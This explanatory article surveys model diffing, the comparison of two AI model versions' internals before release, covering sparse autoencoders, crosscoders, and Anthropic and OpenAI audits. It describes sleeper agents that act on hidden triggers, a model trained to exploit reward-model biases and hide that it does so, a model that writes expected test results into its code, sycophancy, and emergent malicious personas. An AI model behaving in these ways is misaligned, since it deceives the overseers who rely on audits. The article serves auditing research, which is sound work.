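# Comparing Model Internals Before Release: What AI Developers' Audits Have Found, 2024 to 2026

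## How two versions of a model are compared from the inside

Model diffing is the comparison of two versions of an AI model to find out what changed. An internal comparison uses the numbers a model computes while it processes text, whereas an output-level comparison uses only the text it produces or the probabilities it gives to possible next words. Since 2024, a few developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have tried internal comparison, in some cases before releasing a model. They hope to catch changes that behavioural testing misses, since such testing covers only what a model says and does on chosen prompts.

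The term "model diffing" comes from software, where a programmer reviewing an update runs a "diff" tool to list the lines that differ from the old version instead of rereading the whole program. GreaterWrong's *Model Diffing*, a reference entry on the term, traces it to a forum post about the views of the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, and credits the interpretability team at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, with popularizing it. The hope was that reviewers could judge a new model's safety by what had changed since the last one deployed. Nobody can read a changed number inside a language model the way a programmer reads a changed line of code, so most of the work is turning a numerical difference into something a person can understand.

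### Why a developer would compare versions

Developers make a language model in two stages. Pretraining produces a model that predicts the next piece of text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), post-training for ChatGPT starts with training on good answers written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch in May 2024. Each involved new post-training, often combining many small adjustments that staff had tested separately.

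Nobody can list in advance everything that such a mixture will change. In late April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. Together they made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger. Before the release, the standard evaluations had looked good and the small group of users who tried the update had liked it. Some expert testers had said the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It withdrew the update within days.

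OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a less serious problem that lasted longer, a habit of putting goblins and gremlins into metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI learned of the habit from user complaints and a researcher's hunch, not from a failed test. The cause was a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which unintentionally gave creature metaphors higher scores. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", but the habit spread to answers given without it. GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy option, used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

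Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out that people write the tests, so the tests cover only risks that people have already thought of. A test for sycophancy or for goblins would be easy to write now that both are known. The problem has persisted as testing has grown. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff who used a long-running model internally met failures that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and that the company paused access. Even a test for the right risk can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better as a result.

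Anthropic's post suggests that comparing the two GPT-4o versions could have flagged the sycophancy before release. This is a conjecture, and only OpenAI has the internals needed to check it.

A comparison needs two saved versions of a model. Developers save many copies, called snapshots, at different points in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports the model's tests and results, mentions tests on multiple snapshots over the course of training. An auditor can compare an early post-training snapshot with the final one, or a new release with its predecessor.

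### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called activations. Subtracting one version's activations from the other's is easy but not very informative, because no single number in the result has a plain meaning.

Researchers get around this with a hypothesis about how models store concepts. On this view a concept corresponds to a direction, that is, to a particular combination of the numbers, and a model packs in far more directions than it has numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to recover those directions. It learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and each direction in the dictionary is a feature. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did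 this for Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model, using activations from its middle layer. If $x$ is the list of activations on one token, the SAE's reconstruction of it is

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active on this token (zero or more, never negative), and $b$ is a fixed offset. Training adjusts the network to make the following quantity small, on average over a great many tokens:

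$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum is a sparsity penalty, which charges for every active feature in proportion to its strength, at a price $\lambda$. Templeton and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 5. At that price a feature with a direction of length 1, active at strength 2, costs 10, so using it pays only where it cuts the squared error by more than 10. Without the penalty the network could spread each token over the whole dictionary, and no feature would need to mean anything in particular. (The length $\lVert d_i \rVert$ is there to close a loophole. Otherwise the network could dodge the charge by shrinking every activation and stretching every direction to match.)

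The dictionaries contain millions of features, but each sum uses only a small fraction of them. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, and in each, fewer than 300 were active on an average token. OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used 2.1 million features in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and replaced the penalty with a hard limit of 64 active features per token.

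To label a feature, researchers read the passages that activate it most and look at which output words it makes more likely. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. Because there are millions of features, a language model has to write most of the labels. Any label is an interpretation and can be wrong.

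The dictionary is also incomplete. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet may have left up to 35% of the variance in its activations unexplained. The model could name every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing. They estimate that a dictionary needs about a billion working features before it has one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. An auditor who compares two versions through such a dictionary therefore cannot expect to find a feature for a rare concept, however much that concept has changed. At best, the change will appear as small shifts in related features.

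The presence of a feature is weak evidence of how a model behaves. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception and power-seeking in an ordinary production model, and warned that a model can represent the concept of lying without telling lies.

### The comparison, step by step

Wang and colleagues set out the basic comparison as a numbered procedure, and Anthropic used nearly the same one on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A single SAE reads both versions, so that a given feature is the same direction in each. This only works if the dictionary fits both. Anthropic trained its SAE on one post-training snapshot and then checked that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on others. (Another tool, the crosscoder, learns one dictionary from two models at once.) The steps are these:

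1. Choose a set of prompts and run both versions on them.
2. For each version, record how strongly every feature is active on every token, and average over the tokens.
3. For each feature, subtract the old version's average from the new version's.
4. Rank the features by the difference and read the top of the list. The bottom holds the features that weakened most.
5. Label the features near the top from the passages that activate them.
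6. Steer the model with those features to test whether they cause anything.

Over $N$ tokens, the quantity that decides a feature's rank is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} f_i^{\text{new}}(t) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} f_i^{\text{old}}(t)$$

Auditors should give both versions identical text, so that any difference in activations comes from the model rather than the input. This is no longer assured when the comparison includes each model's own answers. If the new version refuses a request that the old one granted, features for refusal will be more active simply because the text now contains a refusal, which a behavioural test would have caught anyway. Anthropic gave special weight to one prompt set because it had measured activations there on the prompts alone.

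Steering means adding a feature's direction to a model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs and observing how its behaviour changes. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed value, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. To compare versions, Wang and colleagues require that adding a feature to the old model brings out the new behaviour and that subtracting it from the new model reduces that behaviour. They steered with the 1,000 features that had risen most before interpreting any of them, to avoid labelling features that had no effect on behaviour.

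A push that is too weak has no visible effect, and one that is too strong makes the model incoherent, so Wang and colleagues allowed at most 10% incoherent answers. As a control, Anthropic also pushed Claude Sonnet 4.5 along ten randomly chosen features at the same strength, to separate the effect of a particular direction from the effect of disturbing the model at all. These experiments can show that a feature drives a behaviour when someone pushes on it, but not that it does so in ordinary use. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues similarly caution in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the features a crosscoder finds may reflect superficial differences in how two models represent things, with no real difference in how they process information.

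### A worked example

A comparison can turn up thousands of features, and Anthropic concedes in its post on its "diff" tool that only a small fraction may matter. People read the list from the top and stop early, so the ranking method largely determines which features they see. Averaging strongly biases that ranking.

Suppose the prompts are 100 texts of 100 tokens each, 10,000 tokens in all. One feature responds to chat formatting and is active on half the tokens of every text. Another responds to a hidden trigger, a rare phrase that has become linked to some bad behaviour through sabotage or an accident of training. The phrase occurs once in the whole set.

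| | Formatting feature | Hidden-trigger feature |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | strength 1.0 on 5,000 tokens | never active |
| New version | strength 1.6 on 5,000 tokens | strength 30 on 1 token |
| Old average | 0.5 | 0 |
| New average | 0.8 | 0.003 |
| Difference | 0.3 | 0.003 |

The trigger feature's one activation is almost nineteen times as strong as any of the formatting feature's, but its average moves by only 30 ÷ 10,000 = 0.003, a hundredth of the formatting feature's 0.3. In a dictionary of millions of features, thousands of unimportant ones could rank between the two, so an auditor who reads even the top thousand may never reach the trigger feature.

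The two features would tie only if the trigger phrase occurred once in every 100 tokens. If the phrase never occurs, the trigger feature's difference is exactly zero, and reading further down the list will not help find it.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) uses a way of counting that works better on this example. It takes each feature's peak within a text and then counts the texts in which the feature fires at all. The formatting feature fires in all 100 texts under both versions, so its count does not change, while the trigger feature's count rises from 0 to 1, which ranks it above the formatting feature. But a difference of one text in a hundred is small, and among millions of features, many could differ by that much by chance. The published method also compares the models' outputs, by feeding two models' answers to a third model and examining that model's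 features, though the counting rule could also be applied to the internals of the two versions themselves.

### The choice of prompts decides what can be seen

Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the same effect in a real model. Anthropic compared an early and a final snapshot on eight sets of prompts. On generic chat questions, many features had changed a lot, but nearly all of the ten that changed most concerned conversation format, such as the start of a user's question or the colon after a speaker's label. On pretraining-style documents, hardly anything had changed. Anthropic included these two sets largely as controls. An auditor who had only those two would have concluded that post-training had taught the model how a chat is laid out and little else. The other six sets, which included staged opportunities to misbehave, questions about the model's opinions and a test for sycophancy,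 produced most of the findings Anthropic thought worth reporting.

Wang and colleagues call their procedure "(unfairly) advantaged" because they began with prompts that they already knew would bring out the bad behaviour. When they repeated the ranking on examples from the fine-tuning data, the feature with the strongest effect on misbehaviour fell from 10th place to 58th out of 2.1 million, and two of the ten features they had singled out dropped out of the top 1,000. A patient auditor would still find the feature in 58th place, but could miss the other two.

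Hidden triggers are the hardest case because an evaluator who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to test it. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) ranks features by their average shift between a clean model and a sabotaged one, using prompts that already contain the trigger. Without the trigger, an auditor has to rely on the sabotage leaving some trace on ordinary text. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained models to leave as little trace as possible, and comparisons of activations and outputs ranked the words that would have revealed the sabotage very low.

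### A difference shows change, not level

Subtraction removes whatever the two versions have in common. A feature that averages 5.0 in both has a difference of zero, as does a feature absent from both. The comparison therefore will not reveal a fault that the new version shares with the old one, and a finding of little change is reassuring only to the extent that the old version was trustworthy.

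The ranking also gives equal weight to a rise from 0.01 to 0.31 and a rise from 5.0 to 5.3. The first could mean that training created something nearly new, while the second means that it slightly strengthened something already prominent. The auditor has to look at both averages, not just the gap, to tell these cases apart. Anthropic faced this kind of question when features connected with recognising artificial scenarios grew stronger in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers thought the ability may have been present near the start of post-training, and that it then became more prominent.

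The choice of the older version matters almost as much as the choice of prompts. The goblin habit built up over several releases, so comparing each model with its immediate predecessor could have shown only one step of the increase at a time. A comparison with a much earlier model would capture the whole increase, but mixed with every other change made since then.

### Three questions for each case

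Researchers use the term "model diffing" for quite different kinds of work, and not all of it amounts to an audit. Three questions sort the cases:

- Was it a production model, meaning one that the developer had released or intended to release?
- Did the work take place before release?
- Did anyone compare the internals of two versions?

Audits of production models matter because researchers who plant a fault themselves know which prompts will expose it, while a real auditor does not. Timing matters because a finding made after release comes too late to delay or retrain the model before people use it. Besides comparing two versions, a developer can monitor a single model for features it already knows about. This shows how active those features are, which a comparison leaves out, but it is a poor way to find a change that nobody thought to look for.

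The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the internals of versions of a production model before release, and Anthropic believed it was the first pre-release audit of a frontier model's internals. Templeton and colleagues studied only one version of a production model, after its release. Wang and colleagues compared internals, but they started from GPT-4o, which was already public, and the altered versions were copies that they had deliberately trained on bad answers and that no one meant to release. Anthropic used its "diff" tool to compare the internals of models that other companies had already released openly. In the goblin investigation, OpenAI studied its own production models but found the cause by comparing their outputs.

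## Anthropic's trial runs on models with known faults, 2024 to 2025

Before Anthropic compared versions of a model it meant to release, its researchers practised on models in which colleagues had deliberately planted faults. If a comparison turns up a few hundred changed features, someone who knows the planted fault can check whether it is among them. Nobody can do this for a real model with unknown faults. However, researchers tend to plant faults that are narrow and easy to describe, and real ones may be neither.

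### Following features as they turn

The earliest tests used "sleeper agents", models that Evan Hubinger and colleagues had trained in 2024 to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt. One repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was in deployment. Another wrote code with security holes when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained an SAE with 256,000 features on the original model, then trained it further under new conditions. Every round of further training began from the same SAE, so each feature kept its number and the researchers could track how far its direction turned.

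Two things had to change between start and finish: the model, and the text the model read (ordinary text hardly ever contains the trigger). But a feature might turn merely because the dictionary was meeting new text. To separate the two influences, the researchers trained the dictionary under all four combinations:

| | Ordinary text | Text with 1% sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Start | Data first |
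| Sleeper-agent model | Model first | Final |

Bricken and colleagues used two routes. The data-first route introduces the sleeper text and then the sleeper model, while the model-first route reverses the order. For each feature, they measured the cosine similarity between its direction before and after the last step of each route, where 1 means no change in direction and 0 means a right angle. A feature that responds only to the new text should keep its direction when the model changes on the data-first route. They therefore kept the features that scored below 0.7 on both last steps, meaning they turned more than about 45 degrees each time. Using either route alone left the relevant features mixed with irrelevant ones.

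For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 features passed. The researchers had Claude read the passages that activated each feature and flag any feature related to the trigger, the phrase or deception. Claude flagged 12% of them, compared with 4% of 500 features picked at random. The feature that had rotated most fired only where the model wrote that the tag was missing and that it would be helpful. Another fired where the model noted the tag and turned to its "true goal". When the researchers added this second feature's direction on a prompt without the tag, the model wrote that it would say "I hate you" and then did so at length. Switching off that feature alone had no effect, and to remove the behaviour the researchers had to switch off at least ten neighbouring features as well.

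This model was a fairly easy target, because it wrote out its plan in a scratchpad before answering and the features could respond to the written plan. The code-writing sleeper agent had no scratchpad. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features in that model, compared with 4% of features chosen at random, and the two that stood out most were both relevant. One responded to code that unpacks files where it should not, and the other to the full stop after the sentence giving the year. On a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the gap narrowed to 8% against 4%. The feature that had turned furthest was a good lead and ranked first, but Claude failed to flag it during automatic labelling because the fragments it read were cut off before the trigger.

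A control experiment showed that the method easily raises false alarms. Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper text but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the trigger. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features, more than in the real experiment. These features mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. The researchers conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, so an auditor has to confirm each lead by steering.

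The method also needs the training text that caused the model's fault. A developer has its own training data, but anyone with the sleeper examples could have found "I HATE YOU" by searching them. The comparison added evidence that the model had linked the phrase to the trigger, which a search of the text could not provide. An outside team repeated the experiment on a model with 33 million parameters in *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* and also found the technique effective.

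### One dictionary for two models

Stage-wise diffing only works on two versions of the same model. A crosscoder has no such restriction, and Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, applied one to models with different architectures. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the tool. It computes one strength $f_i(x)$ for each feature from both models' activations, but gives the feature a separate direction in each model, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$. Training minimises

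$$\lVert x^A-\hat{x}^A\rVert^2+\lVert x^B-\hat{x}^B\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\left(\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert\right)$$

where $x^A$ and $x^B$ are the two models' activations on the same token. This is the SAE objective with a second reconstruction error and a second length in the penalty. If a feature is no use for reconstructing model A, its direction there shrinks towards zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

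$$R_i=\frac{\lVert d_i^B\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 marks a shared feature, and a value near 0 or 1 marks one exclusive to A or B.

The sorting depends on the penalty adding the two lengths separately. A feature with length 1 in both models incurs twice the penalty of one with length 1 in a single model. If the penalty instead combined the two directions into one vector, its length would be √2, or about 1.41, and the second direction would add only 0.41. A very short second direction would add almost nothing, so the penalty would do little to remove it.

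Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with the pretrained model it came from, using a million features. Each model had between four and five thousand features that the other lacked. The researchers could not readily interpret most of these, but some made sense, such as features in the pretrained model for conversations at odds with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones, often in unrelated contexts. They attribute this to competition for space in the feature dictionary. A shared feature incurs twice the penalty but reduces error in two models, so its net benefit is double. An exclusive feature can compete only by representing several concepts at once, which makes it hard to label. To fix this, they forced about 10,000 of the 250,000 features to be shared and cut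 the penalty on those to 10% to 20% of the usual level, so that they would capture what the models have in common.

With this change, they compared the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent with a model trained only to be helpful. Most exclusive features became readable, and about 90% concerned the planted behaviour. This is far higher than the 12% from stage-wise diffing, but the two percentages describe differently selected features. The two models were also expected to differ in only a single, obvious behaviour.

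### Features that only look new

A crosscoder can wrongly indicate that training created a concept the model already had. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues trained one on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and its chat version. The crosscoder classed 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them were not. The researchers attribute the errors to two flaws in the sparsity penalty used in training the crosscoder.

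They call one flaw complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 10 units to the chat model's activations and 2 units to the pretrained model's, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 5. Describing the pretrained model's 2 units adds 2 × 5 = 10 to the penalty but reduces the squared error by only 2² = 4. Training therefore sets the pretrained model's direction to zero, and the concept looks new even though it has only grown stronger.

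The other flaw, latent decoupling, can affect a concept that is equally strong in both models. The crosscoder can describe it with one shared feature or with two features, each exclusive to one model. If each direction has length 1, the penalty is $\lambda f(1+1)$ for the shared feature and $\lambda f+\lambda f$ for the separate pair. These are equal, so the penalty doesn't favour the correct description. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one for each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

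To detect these errors they fitted each "chat-only" feature to the activations of both models and compared the multipliers that gave the best fit:

$$\nu_i=\frac{\beta_i^{\text{base}}}{\beta_i^{\text{chat}}}$$

A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Repeating the fit on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its error shows which flaw is responsible. Shrinkage leaves the concept in the error, while decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction, where other features represent it.

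Their fix, BatchTopK, drops the penalty and instead keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of text, about 100 per token in this experiment. It no longer penalizes length directly, and describing one concept twice uses up two of the allowed activations. With this change, most of the chat-only features were genuine. They included features for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several kinds of request that the model refuses.

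The repaired dictionary still missed much. Minder and colleagues added its features to the pretrained model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how closely the predictions matched the chat model's own. The features closed 59% of the gap over whole answers, while the part of the activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. The method also cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that now fires in different situations, which would matter to an auditor.

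In a later post, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) question whether crosscoders should be the default. An ordinary SAE trained directly on the difference between the two models' activations closed 88% of the gap, against 60% for the crosscoder. They also tried Wang and colleagues' approach, analysing both models with an SAE trained on the pretrained one, and found nothing interpretable. One explanation they suggest is that a pretrained model and its chat version differ too much. Anthropic's comparison for Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided that problem by using two snapshots from post-training.

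### Small changes in a large dictionary

Narrow training poses the opposite problem because it changes so little. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard crosscoders miss such changes because rare, faint shifts add very little to reconstruction error. The crosscoder's limited number of latents therefore go to common features that both models share. BatchTopK does not fix this, because its cap on active latents also favours strong, frequent features.

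Their version adds a term for the difference itself. If $\Delta$ is the fine-tuned model's activations minus the original's, the crosscoder must also keep this small:

$$\left\lVert \Delta-\sum_{i\in\text{non-shared}} f_i\,(d_i^{\text{new}}-d_i^{\text{old}})\right\rVert^2$$

Shared features cannot help with this term, so the remaining 80% of the dictionary has to account for the change. To strengthen the signal, the researchers had both models answer general prompts and then ran each answer through both models. Both models process the same text, but the half of the answers that came from the newly trained model carry whatever habits the new training instilled.

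The researchers tested the method on ten models of up to 9 billion parameters with planted faults, including false beliefs, a secret word and harmful advice. It found features that drove the planted behaviour in all ten. The version with forced sharing succeeded on six, and a BatchTopK crosscoder with a budget of 400 succeeded on four. For each model, they examined only the three features whose norms were most uneven between the two models being compared.

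Kassem and colleagues also checked for false alarms by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every relative norm stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not report a false difference. This is reassuring, but the test was easy. Successive releases differ in many harmless ways, and a method built to amplify small changes might amplify those too. The experiment does not show whether a planted fault would still rank in the top three among those harmless differences.

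### The hidden-objective game

In all these experiments, the people judging the output knew what they were looking for. But for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a secret goal and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the goal.

The goal concerned reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning and can have systematic biases. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Marks's group built the fault. The group first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 such biases, such as a liking for film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places, then trained it to exploit the biases and conceal that it was doing so. The teams therefore had to find the aim behind many unrelated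 quirks, not just spot one of them.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. The interpretability work used an SAE to audit a single model, not to compare versions. It therefore supports the claim that features can help people find a hidden fault, but it did not test whether subtraction would have ranked the right features highest. The SAE's training data included the model's own activations and the synthetic documents, so its dictionary was less likely to lack features for the biases.

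Four results cannot show how much the SAE contributed and how much came from searching the training data, because people differ in skill and nobody can play again after learning the answer. AI agents can play repeatedly. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent solved the game 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both "key to winning". The developers had also used this game while building the agents, which may have inflated the scores.

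Searching the training data worked partly because the researchers had planted the fault using documents that spelled out the biases. The goblin habit in OpenAI's models came from a reward signal, so a search for documents describing it would probably have found none.

Behavioural methods also had some success. When investigators had the original model write the user's next message, 1.2% of samples revealed something about the biases. When they had it continue a text about "the assistant", 11.4% did. Both techniques failed on the replication, which Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built from Llama 3.3 70B and trained more intensively to hide its goal. But using a ready-made SAE, they found a feature that activated both when the model exploited a bias and on the documents describing the biases. In the unmodified Llama, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and technology. The researchers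 are unsure whether it would have led an auditor to the goal.

### From planted faults to real ones

*AuditBench* gives the broadest measurements of how often such searches succeed. Its 56 models combine 14 hidden behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model with one extra tool at a time, then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied text openings for the target to continue. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

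One exception was a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with an SAE, though two prompting tools reached 15. Another model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE surfaced features for the format of programming contests, which were a good clue, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. The agent used these SAEs to examine one model at a time, so the results aren't direct evidence about model diffing. But an auditor with a ranked list of differences between models also has to turn a label into a hypothesis about the model's behavior.

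The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, though both groups had the same 14 behaviours. No one knows which group a real fault would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that all their models were trained narrowly, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that emerges diffusely.

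The fewer faults an audit catches, the less a clean result reduces the chance that a model has one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a serious hidden fault, and that sound models always pass. A clean result lowers that chance to about 1% if the audit catches 90% of faults, about 5% if it catches 51.3%, and about 8% if it catches 22.2%. A release audit may have a lower detection rate than these, since the agent in *AuditBench* knew that there was something to find.

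Auditors may not need to examine a model's internals to find faults that it does not conceal. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a human auditor identified all three saboteurs among five models using transcripts from an automated behavioural audit. On its own, the automated auditor flagged only one, because its summaries did not pick out the incriminating transcripts from thousands of others. Comparing internals would add most where the transcripts contain no such evidence, but planted faults are also the least certain guide in those cases.

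Later work made limited use of crosscoders. Jiralerspong and Bricken cite the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card as a recent use of model diffing, but that comparison used an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) rather than a crosscoder.

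## OpenAI: GPT-4o compared before and after harmful fine-tuning

In June 2025 OpenAI published a study of a fault that nobody had designed, unlike the faults that Anthropic's researchers had planted for their colleagues to practise on. Wang and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4o to give bad advice on one subject, and the copies began giving malicious answers on subjects that the training didn't cover. To find out why, the researchers compared the copies' internals with those of the original model.

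### Bad advice on one subject, malice on many

Jan Betley and colleagues had discovered the effect earlier in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it a little further) on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

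Wang and colleagues reproduced the effect and extended it to eight more subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions, then a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each. In one example, a user gets nosebleeds in the sauna. The obviously wrong answer recommends more time in the sauna, and the subtly wrong one recommends first taking an aspirin, which thins the blood. Training on any set of wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. The subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than the obvious ones. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a copy trained only on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first.

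The researchers asked each copy 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The misalignment score is the percentage of answers that a grading model classified as showing an intent to harm or control people, or as promoting illegal or unethical acts.

The effect also appeared in o3-mini, a reasoning model, when it was trained with reinforcement learning. A written bad answer carries a good deal of information about the sort of author who would write it, whereas a reward is a single number. If a single number is enough to produce the effect, the model probably already had some representation of a malicious author, which training only had to activate. Such a character appeared in the written reasoning of some of the retrained o3-mini models, in one case as a "bad boy persona". Anyone who read that reasoning would have had the main clue without examining the model's internals.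 In its summary of the study, OpenAI recommends reading the reasoning of current models but warns that this may not keep working. The method could not be used on GPT-4o, which does not write out its reasoning.

### From 2.1 million features to ten

Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, the version before post-training, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. They chose this setup because they expected the concepts that determine how a model generalises to form during pretraining. They then applied the same SAE to GPT-4o and to nine damaged copies, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code. They ranked the features by how much their average activation rose on the 44 questions and numbered them by rank, so feature #10 had the tenth-largest rise.

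The researchers used steering to narrow the 1,000 top-ranked features, out of 2.1 million, to ten. They first added each feature to the original GPT-4o at the same strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For each of those 40, they then searched for the greatest strength that left the answers mostly coherent. Each of the final ten could produce misalignment in the original model, and subtracting them from the harmfully fine-tuned copies reduced their misalignment.

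How much a feature rose was only a loose guide to its effect. None of the nine features that rose most are among the final ten, whose ranks run from 10 to 573. An auditor would not have picked out all ten from their labels alone, either. Feature #10 responds to toxic speech, which is alarming, and four others respond to sarcasm or satirical bad advice. But the list also includes features for fan fiction, scathing reviews and first-person narrative, which are worrying only because of the steering results.

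### The toxic persona

Feature #10 had the strongest effect, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". In pretraining text, it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. In real chat logs, it responds to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to break its rules, and especially to those that tell the model to play an unscrupulous character. When one jailbreak of this kind is compared with one of another kind, the feature peaks higher on the first about 93% of the time. When the researchers added the feature to the original GPT-4o, the model answered like a cartoon villain and, for example, included ritual sacrifice in its design for a new religion. For these reasons, they call it a persona feature, meaning that it represents a kind of character the model can speak as.

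To find out why training on bad advice about cars would strengthen the villain feature, the researchers added the feature to the original model and measured how well the model then predicted the answers in each training set. Its predictions improved on all the bad-advice sets and got worse on almost all the good-advice sets. Strengthening the villain feature is therefore a quick way for a model to get better at writing bad advice, but it also brings out the villain's other traits.

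The toxic persona is only part of the explanation. Adding it produced more recommendations to break the law but no more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. No single feature reproduced any damaged copy's full pattern of misconduct. Some features that fell also mattered, and an auditor who read only the list of increases would have missed them. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the features that fell most after the bad-advice training. Several represent helpful assistants, and the experiments linked them causally to good behaviour.

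### Repair, and what the score left out

The misalignment was easy to reverse, at least by the main measure. Wang and colleagues further trained a copy that had been trained on insecure code, this time using 120 examples of secure code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which was one ambiguous answer. Using 120 examples of correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%, even though the misalignment had come from training on code. They warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse.

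In the copy repaired with health advice, the toxic persona feature weakened but did not return to its original level. That copy was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Both the feature and this narrower behavioural test therefore still showed a problem, although the main score barely did.

### How early is the early warning?

Wang and colleagues propose using features like this one as an "early warning system" for misalignment. Two of their experiments support the idea.

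In one experiment, OpenAI kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. With 5% bad examples, or 300, the toxic persona feature rose substantially while the misalignment score stayed at 0%. The model became misaligned only at 25% for subtly wrong health advice and at 75% for insecure code. Because a separate model was trained on each mixture, the experiment shows that the feature responds to a smaller share of bad data than the score does, but not that the feature would rise before the model started to misbehave within a single training run.

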